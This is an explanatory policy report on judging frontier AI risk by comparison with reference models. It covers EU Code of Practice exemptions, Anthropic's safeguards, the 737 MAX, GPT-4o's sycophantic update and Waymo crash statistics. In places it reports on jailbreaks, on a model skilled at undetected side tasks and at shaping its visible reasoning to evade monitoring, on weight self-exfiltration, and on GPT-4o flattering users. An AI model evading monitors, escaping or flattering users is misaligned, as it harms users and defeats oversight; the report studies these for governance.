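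The old safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers can get round this with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that makes a model ignore its restrictions. A jailbreak does little damage if the model cannot help much, so the same weakness can become dangerous in a more capable model. Anthropic's advisers thought most of the danger lay in help with long projects over many conversations, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many different requests.

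For Opus 4, Anthropic added separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also monitored conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. The earlier security measures were meant to stop opportunistic thieves from taking the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls aimed at sophisticated criminals and other attackers not backed by a state, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

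Anthropic started preparing these measures before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them. This was sensible, because a developer that waits for the comparison may learn that its safeguards are too weak just when it wants to release the model. Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it reserved the right to remove the new protections if the model had not.

By September 2026, the presumption had carried over to later models. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crossed a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But the model was generally more capable than models Anthropic already treated as having crossed it, so Anthropic applied the same kinds of protection. Using comparison to add safeguards is much safer than using it to exempt a model from them, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards instead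 of missing ones.

### How much can change in a year

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real paid freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 41.3% on the index, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 17.9%.

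Out of 1,000 such projects, the best agent of 2025 would have completed about 25 to a professional standard, and Fable 5.2 about 413. Even if the new model completed every project the old one could, about 388 of its successes, or 94%, would be on projects where the old one failed. Although the index does not measure danger and most freelance work is harmless, an assessor who relied on the old agent's record would have no experience of competent AI work on most of the projects the new one can complete. Customers are also likely to hand over far more work to an agent that often succeeds.

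The size of the step also depends on the test. Fable's score on the index more than doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose only from 65.6% to 74.2%. A rule that allows comparison only between models of similar capability must therefore specify which capabilities count. Otherwise, a developer can choose a test on which the step looks small.

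### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later, it approved the 737 MAX as a change to that aircraft type rather than as a new type. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Under the American changed-product rule, a modified aircraft must generally meet the safety standards in force when its maker applies for approval. The maker may use older standards if the change is not significant, for parts the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer standards would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If the changes are so extensive that the aircraft needs a substantially complete investigation, the maker must apply for a new type certificate.

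The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. This version relied on one sensor at a time, and on both fatal flights false sensor readings set it off repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals.

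The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. Information about MCAS was scattered, and the FAA did not fully understand the final design. Moving the tail, reading a sensor and relying on pilots to correct a fault were all familiar, but MCAS combined them in a new way. The panel recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including other systems and the crew.

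The generation of the 737 before the MAX was also approved as a changed type, and it had a good safety record. However, that record could not show how pilots would cope with MCAS, software that their earlier aircraft did not have. Language models pose an additional difficulty because developers often discover a model's new abilities only by testing it after training, whereas Boeing's engineers knew that they had added MCAS.

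### Choosing how much to assess again

One remedy is to assess the new ability fully and compare the model with an earlier one on everything else. French railways treat innovations this way, which concentrates scarce expertise where the old evidence is weakest. No earlier model can serve as a reference for the new ability, so assessors may need to compare the model with people.

Anthropic examined whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In one harmless exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other teams. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been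 impossible without the model.

Even so, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the experts needed for weapons work. It still had poor strategic judgement, produced few original ideas and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Assessors can therefore measure a model against human experts, but the comparison does not settle how close to expert performance a model must come to be dangerous.

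Assessing only the new ability works if developers can identify it and if it leaves the rest of the model's risk unchanged. New abilities are hard to identify in a language model, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a change can affect the risk of the rest of a system. After a large step in capability, there is therefore a better case for reassessing the whole model than for assessing only what is new. Assessors can then look for dangerous combinations, such as a tendency to bypass restrictions that was already known from earlier models and a new skill at hacking.

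The main objection is that testing takes too long. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, described earlier, lasted eight weeks, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. As a compromise, Anthropic uses the system cards it publishes between regular Risk Reports to explain how each new model changes the latest assessment. It may skip expensive tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when a model does not advance the frontier.

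Making small updates to an earlier assessment saves effort, but can miss what a full assessment would reveal. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, but judged that it did not raise the risk above the level in the August assessment. That may be correct, but if each later model gets slightly better at avoiding monitoring, assessors should measure the change from the last model they examined in full, not just from the previous release.

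A rule-maker must also decide how large a change should trigger a full assessment. Under US medical device law, the test is whether new technology raises different questions of safety, while under the EU's code of practice it is whether a model brings "materially different" risk scenarios. Either test gives a developer a reason to describe something new as a small extension of something old. Boeing had this incentive with MCAS. Its employees worried in 2013 that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to stricter certification and training requirements, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

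The strictest remedy is to ban developers from using comparisons to justify releasing a model with a major new capability. They would then have much less reason to look for a baseline that makes the model seem safe. The ban makes most sense for what OpenAI calls Critical capability, where the threat has no ready precedent. But if nobody can estimate the absolute risk well enough to meet the alternative standard, the ban prevents release altogether. That may be right for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be excessive for one whose new capability is video editing.

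The ban could also exclude useful evidence if it applied to the whole assessment. A predecessor's record can reveal recurring faults, and comparing the two models can show that the new one is worse at something both can do. A narrower rule would allow this evidence but require a separate argument that the new capability is acceptably safe.

Developers can sometimes avoid part of the problem by keeping the new ability from most users. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, most Claude applications send it to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5. If the safeguards caught every dangerous request, users would get no more help with them than the older models already gave. If they miss 1%, the remaining risk could be much more than 1% of the risk without safeguards, because attackers will look for the requests that get through. This arrangement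 also doesn't control what the new model might do on its own while working inside the company.

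## Legal provisions that lighten duties for models no riskier than a reference

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some checks on a new model if it is no riskier than one the developer can already vouch for. The Code supplements the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

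The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces that chapter, published in July 2025. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed up to it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. Every developer must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer explains its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Appendix 2 lightens some duties for "similarly safe or safer" models.

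The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. Many of those would be weaker than models that developers had already assessed. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes the exemption as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier. He gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the work will go into Opus.

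### Which models can serve as the reference

A developer can use a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, its developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer comparing the models has sufficient visibility into the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
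- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The AI Office has to receive the report but does not have to approve it. A developer can therefore use its own favourable judgement of one model as the baseline for others, unless the AI Office objects.

Models released before the chapter can serve as references without even that judgement. They include OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of the most advanced models at the time. The drafters had a practical reason to admit older models, since no model could have completed the Code's assessment before the Code existed. US law makes a similar allowance for medical devices marketed before 1976. The Code's allowance has no end date, so a developer could still use o3 as the reference for a small model released in 2030, although nobody ever had to assess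 o3 under the Code.

The visibility condition mostly limits developers to using their own models as references. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company building its first large model will therefore usually have no reference model, while an established rival can choose among several generations of its own.

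### When a new model counts as similarly safe

A new model must also meet three conditions for each risk on which its developer wants to use the exemption:

- The developer foresees no "materially different" scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on any relevant benchmark, whether of general capability or of abilities specific to that risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
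- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must judge the benchmark scores and known differences with a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. The Code sets no numerical thresholds for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

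Because general capability counts for every risk, a new generation of frontier models will rarely qualify. A model that is much better at mathematics and programming fails the benchmark condition for biological weapons even if its biology scores have not changed. The provision therefore rarely applies to the hardest comparisons, between a model and a much weaker predecessor. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was no riskier than Claude Fable 5 because it was no more capable overall. The EU test is similar but stricter, since a model fails if it scores clearly higher on even one relevant benchmark.

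The benchmarks can be "light-weight", but the developer must still make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do when running them, including by fine-tuning it where appropriate. It cannot rely on low scores that result from the model's refusals. The weakest part of the test is the word "known", because a developer that looks less hard will know of fewer differences. The duty to examine the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities limits this problem, but outsiders often find what a developer has missed, and the exemption removes the requirement to involve them.

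### What the developer can skip

| Usual duty | What the exemption removes | Where the model must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Tests by independent outside evaluators | On the risk concerned |
| Outside research after release | Free access for independent evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | On the risk concerned |
| Regular reporting | An updated Model Report every six months | On every identified risk |
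| Publication about the model | A public summary of its Model Report | Not specified |
| Publication about the company | A public summary of its safety framework | All of the company's models must qualify |

Dropping the outside evaluation probably saves the most time before release. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and finding qualified evaluators can take just as long. A developer without the exemption may also release without an outside evaluation if an early search finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not explicitly require this of a developer with the exemption.

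The exemption from six-monthly updates will have limited effect, because only a company's most capable models need these updates and a model that qualifies is normally no more capable than its reference. The company benefits mainly when the two models are about equally capable, or when it has withdrawn the reference from the market.

Most other duties remain. The developer must still complete the full assessment before release, including risk scenarios, its own evaluations, an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. It must also maintain its safeguards, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. In that report, the developer must explain how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions.

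The Code's exemptions are narrower than some readers expect. They lift the duty to give outside evaluators access after release, for example, but the developer must still monitor the model. Campos said that developers would have "very few specific things to do" on their smaller models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would let a developer run lighter evaluations, simplify its reports and reduce its monitoring after release, though METR notes that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

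The Code gives the broader view some support. It says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and Appendix 2 mentions "reduced" as well as exempted parts of the assessment. But the explicit permission not to repeat earlier work covers only previous assessments of the same model. A developer that copied its conclusions about Opus into its report on Haiku would need to explain why they also held for Haiku.

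### A smaller model, then a better one

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model called Large and now trains a cheaper model, Small, to imitate it. It later trains Small on more scientific papers to produce a revised version. All three run on the company's own servers with the same filters for dangerous requests.

| Benchmark | Large | Small | Revised Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 80% | 70% | 72% |
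| Biology | 60% | 51% | 62% |
| Hacking | 45% | 30% | 31% |

Small probably meets the benchmark condition for both biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company finds no new scenario for either risk and no known difference that would make an attack more likely. Terrorists who can use Large under the same safeguards gain little from a weaker copy.

Manipulation is a harder case. If Small costs a tenth as much to run, a propagandist can send ten times as many personalised messages for the same money. Even if each message is slightly less persuasive, the total effect could be much greater. The Code lists scale and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so the company would have reasonable grounds to believe this risk had increased. It would then need outside evaluators for manipulation but not for weapons or hacking.

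The revised model scores two points higher than Large on biology. If the benchmark has 400 questions and the two sets of answers are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 7.7 points. A margin of error this large is hardly negligible, though the company might claim that the models are equal within it. Since the Code requires a safety margin to cover measurement error, the company should consider what would follow if the true increase were 7.7 points.

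Suppose the company runs a similar benchmark with 4,000 questions and gets the same scores. The interval narrows to between 0.2 and 3.8 points, so the revised model is probably better at biology. The model can still qualify if the increase is minor and does not materially raise the risk. The company would have to argue that even 3.8 points would give an attacker no meaningful help, but there is no accepted way to convert benchmark points into successful attacks. The argument would be weak if the extra points came from questions about growing viruses, and much stronger if they came from questions about plant classification.

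If the company cannot make that argument, it needs outside evaluators for biological weapons, who must have access to the model after release. The revised model can keep its exemption for hacking. Whether the company must publish a summary is unclear, because the Code does not specify whether a model has to qualify on every risk for the company to avoid publishing one.

The result could also change if the company let people download Small's weights. Users could then remove the safeguards, which they cannot do with Large, and this could materially raise the risk even though Small scores lower on every benchmark.

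### Whether an exempted model can become a reference

Suppose the revised Small qualifies and the company wants to compare its next model, which scores 64% on biology, with it. The Code does not directly address this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. The same method gives conflicting answers here.

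Read literally, Appendix 2 seems to let a model serve as a reference even if it has had no outside evaluation. A reference must have completed the full assessment, which every model must complete before release. The rules for that assessment require outside evaluators "unless" the model is similarly safe or safer, so such a model can follow the rules without any outside evaluation. If the company has also found the risks acceptable and sent in its report, the revised Small appears to meet the condition.

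The surrounding text suggests the opposite. If a reference loses its status, a developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it, which implies that a model with exemptions has not completed every part. The Code also requires developers to interpret it in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours a stricter reading. Under the looser reading, a company could release a series of models, each slightly better at biology than the last, without any outsider having to test one after the first. If the original reference dated from before July 2025, there might have been no outside test at all.

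The stricter reading is more convincing, but a developer could defend the literal one in good faith. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring the reference model to have had an outside evaluation for the relevant risk, or by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that had such an evaluation.

### When the reference turns out to be unsafe

A reference loses its status if, for example, new evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A developer whose model relied on that reference then has six months to find another suitable one or complete everything the exemption had let the developer skip. A company that released a new version every ten weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, could replace the affected model twice before the deadline.

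The developer must still respond to the danger during the six months. The Code treats a reference and the models compared with it as "similar models", and gives a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a Model Report. The developer should make the update within a reasonable time and base it on a new full assessment. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards as necessary. The six months are for obtaining a missing outside evaluation or a better comparison, but the developer makes the urgent decisions in the meantime, possibly without the outside evidence that would have been most useful.

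### Security measures for models weaker than an open one

Under a separate exemption in Commitment 6 of the Code, developers need not protect a model against theft and unauthorised access if it is less capable than at least one open model. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is available for free.

This comparison is much looser than the one in Appendix 2. The Code does not require the open model to be safe or to have been assessed, and it does not require a safety margin or a comparison of safeguards. It does not explain what "inferior" means when one model is better at biology and the other at programming. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if its model were worse than the open model at every dangerous task, since a thief could steal it for its biology capabilities even if the open model were better at programming.

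The release of a single open model can change the duties of every other developer. If open models are nine months behind the best closed ones, a closed model could lose its mandatory protection about nine months after it comes out. The change is hard to reverse, because people keep copies of open models even after the developer withdraws them. In this respect, Commitment 6 works like the companies' competitor clauses, although it affects only security.

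The argument from theft does not cover everything these measures protect against. They must defend a model against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, and against insiders, including AI models. They include background checks on staff, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere, and checks for tampering with training data. Even when an open model is on the internet, sabotage of a closed model with millions of users can still do harm. The closed model's escape can also be dangerous, particularly if it has worse tendencies than the open one. A narrower exemption could drop the measures against theft and keep those against sabotage and escape.

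### The exemption California dropped

California's legislature considered a broader exemption in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Early versions included a "limited duty exemption" from most of these requirements for a model that did not have, and would not come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer could show this by comparing the model with a reference model, if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. The reference could be a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had the exemption.

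SB 1047 therefore explicitly allowed the chain of references that the EU Code leaves uncertain. This was less dangerous under SB 1047 because each model had to score lower than its reference, so benchmark scores could only fall along the chain, whereas the minor increases allowed by the EU Code could let them rise. SB 1047 was also stricter about mistakes, requiring a developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith to report the error and stop operating the model until it met the full requirements.

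Lawmakers removed the exemption before the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. By the time it passed, the bill was limited mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small developers were already outside it and there was less need for an exemption. The exemption had also been a burden because developers had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury, a requirement that critics of the bill opposed.

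### How OpenAI and the AI Office have approached the EU rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), commits the company to deciding every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. Citing Appendix 2.2, OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer."

OpenAI's version is looser than the Code in two ways. The Code waives the six-monthly update only if the model qualifies on each identified risk. OpenAI leaves out this condition, but METR's revised template of November 2025 includes it. The Code also excuses an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed, whereas OpenAI considers only whether the model's capabilities have "materially" changed. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would need an update under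 the Code but might not under OpenAI's wording. However, OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, which should cover serious changes of this kind.

The framework's only statement on outside evaluation is that OpenAI "may" seek input from independent experts. The Code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. The framework is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may be more precise. The summary names no model that OpenAI treats as similarly safe or safer.

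The public may never learn which models have used the exemption, because it also removes the duty to publish a summary of the Model Report. A company may still publish one, and OpenAI says it releases details of its assessments when it launches a model. But the detailed justification goes to the AI Office, which is therefore the main check on whether developers apply the conditions properly.

The Office only recently gained the power to enforce these rules. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

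Martino Lena objects that developers do not have to disclose that they are making a choice when they define "safe" or decide they have tested enough. Appendix 2 is better in one respect, because developers that use it must justify the comparison to the AI Office. But they still choose the benchmarks and decide which increases are minor. The Office could check those choices by running the same benchmarks on both models or by selecting others that the developer left out.

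CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office told signatories in July that they should use competitor clauses, or "marginal-risk" clauses, only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Appendix 2 is easier to defend than these clauses because its reference must be a model whose risks the developer has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptable.

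## Checking the comparison after release

When a developer compares two models before release, it is predicting how they will behave in use. After release, it can check that prediction against real customer requests.

### Staged release and randomised comparison

In a staged release, a developer gives the new model to a small share of users, watches for problems, and widens access if it finds none. The evidence is best if the developer randomly assigns each user to the old or new model, which software companies call an A/B test. Both groups then contain similar people using the models during the same news events and school exams, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. Comparing this month's complaints with last month's gives much weaker evidence, because the users and their requests may have changed.

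The developer should compare incidents per unit of use, not totals. If the new model draws 30 complaints in 10 million conversations and the old one draws 20 in 2 million, the new model has more complaints but less than a third of the old model's rate.

The developer can also decide in advance how many incidents would lead it to withdraw the new model. Suppose the old model would cause 10 incidents on average during the trial, and the developer withdraws the new one at the sixteenth. A model that is no worse would reach that limit by chance about 5% of the time, and one that is twice as dangerous would reach it 84% of the time. The developer should set the limit beforehand because, by the time incidents occur, the new model will also have satisfied customers whom the developer will be reluctant to disappoint.

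All this works well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as rude answers or broken code. A rare harm may not occur at all during the trial. A hidden one may go unreported, because people who believe a false answer don't complain and terrorists don't report that the model helped them. Randomisation also fails when the harm falls on outsiders. If the new model writes better malware, the victims may use either model or neither, so the two groups of users will look the same. Some harms also can't be reversed by restoring the old model, even if the developer does so within a day, such as those from a virus that someone has already released.

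### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

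Before the launch, OpenAI had compared the versions using offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk at length with each new model. Some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to a few people's unease and launched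 the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, so they partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

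By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring worked quickly because a huge number of people could see the fault and the old version was still available. But OpenAI had expanded the release from the first users to all users in about a day, which left almost no time for a small group to expose the problem first. Restoring the old model also could not undo any decisions people had made on the new one's advice.

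OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and planning an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A non-inferiority test would not have caught this, because sycophancy was not among the measures OpenAI had chosen. A model can therefore pass every comparison and still be worse. The testers' unease was the only warning, but a company that blocked a launch whenever testers felt vaguely uneasy would release very little. More practically, OpenAI could have measured the problem by giving both versions the same few hundred prompts in which a user describes a foolish plan, and counting how often each version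 endorsed it.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

In automated driving, companies can compare actual harm because crashes are visible and fairly common, and they can count them per mile. The most extensive data come from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

The latest peer-reviewed study of crash rates is Waymo's own *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks that the researchers derived from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

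Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, using the same methods. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The reduction in these serious crashes is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

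*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places, excluding freeways. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo did better.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to the human rate | 95% interval |
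|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report to police | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Because there were only three cyclist crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the human rate. More driving has since reduced this uncertainty. Waymo's figures to June 2026 include 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

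These results do not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a different baseline, human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

The results also don't show that Waymo's latest software is as safe as the version before it. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It relies on pre-release testing and a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. An AI developer that replaces its model every ten weeks has the same problem, since it may retire a model before enough harm has occurred to judge the model's safety.

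### Disputes over the human benchmark

Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report any physical contact between a driverless car and something else, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, including a third of those with injuries. The rules now set a minimum level of property damage, but the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 predate that change. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, 64 qualified. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at about 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06. That would have been unfair to Waymo because many of the incidents were trivial, but it shows that the result depends on how the researchers judged them. Comparing airbag deployments or serious injuries requires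 less judgement.

Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. Yet the two teams' overall reductions are almost identical, at 82% and 81%. Teoh and colleagues used a lower human rate but also excluded many of Waymo's minor crashes. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

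Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found injuries in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% too.

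Nobody can calculate a crash rate for most other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the national database contains no mileage and that only Waymo volunteers it. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, and found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a company could have a reassuring mix and its cars could still crash far too often. A register of AI incidents wouldn't allow anyone to calculate incident rates either, unless developers also reported how much people use each model.

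Jang's study also illustrates the danger of letting companies describe their own incidents. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way from the companies' accounts.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a stricter baseline that Waymo also uses, an imaginary driver who is always sober and watching the road. Waymo can compare its software's ability to avoid collisions with this driver's, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The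 Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association takes the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Both have a point, because the comparison is a good reason to let Waymo's cars replace human drivers but can't determine how many road deaths are acceptable.

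### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a stricter baseline than the average driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer with them than without them. The government published draft principles in June 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date for comments.

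Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one and it might delay the safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British deployments will be too small at first to provide enough data, local crash records are not always reliable, and crash figures become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle.

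The draft instead contains ten principles, many of which describe behaviour that an examiner could test, such as obeying traffic laws and anticipating hazards. Any data a company uses about human drivers should come from comparable places and represent sober, attentive people who follow the rules. The government must then report every year on how far the vehicles meet the Act's two aims.

The department assumes that cars will be as safe as careful drivers if they behave like them. That is plausible, but a machine can fail in ways that an examiner would not think to test. For example, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The yearly reports should eventually reveal such faults if they are common enough. But the first aim will be hard to check with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent people drive.

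### How much use a rare harm requires

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human one.

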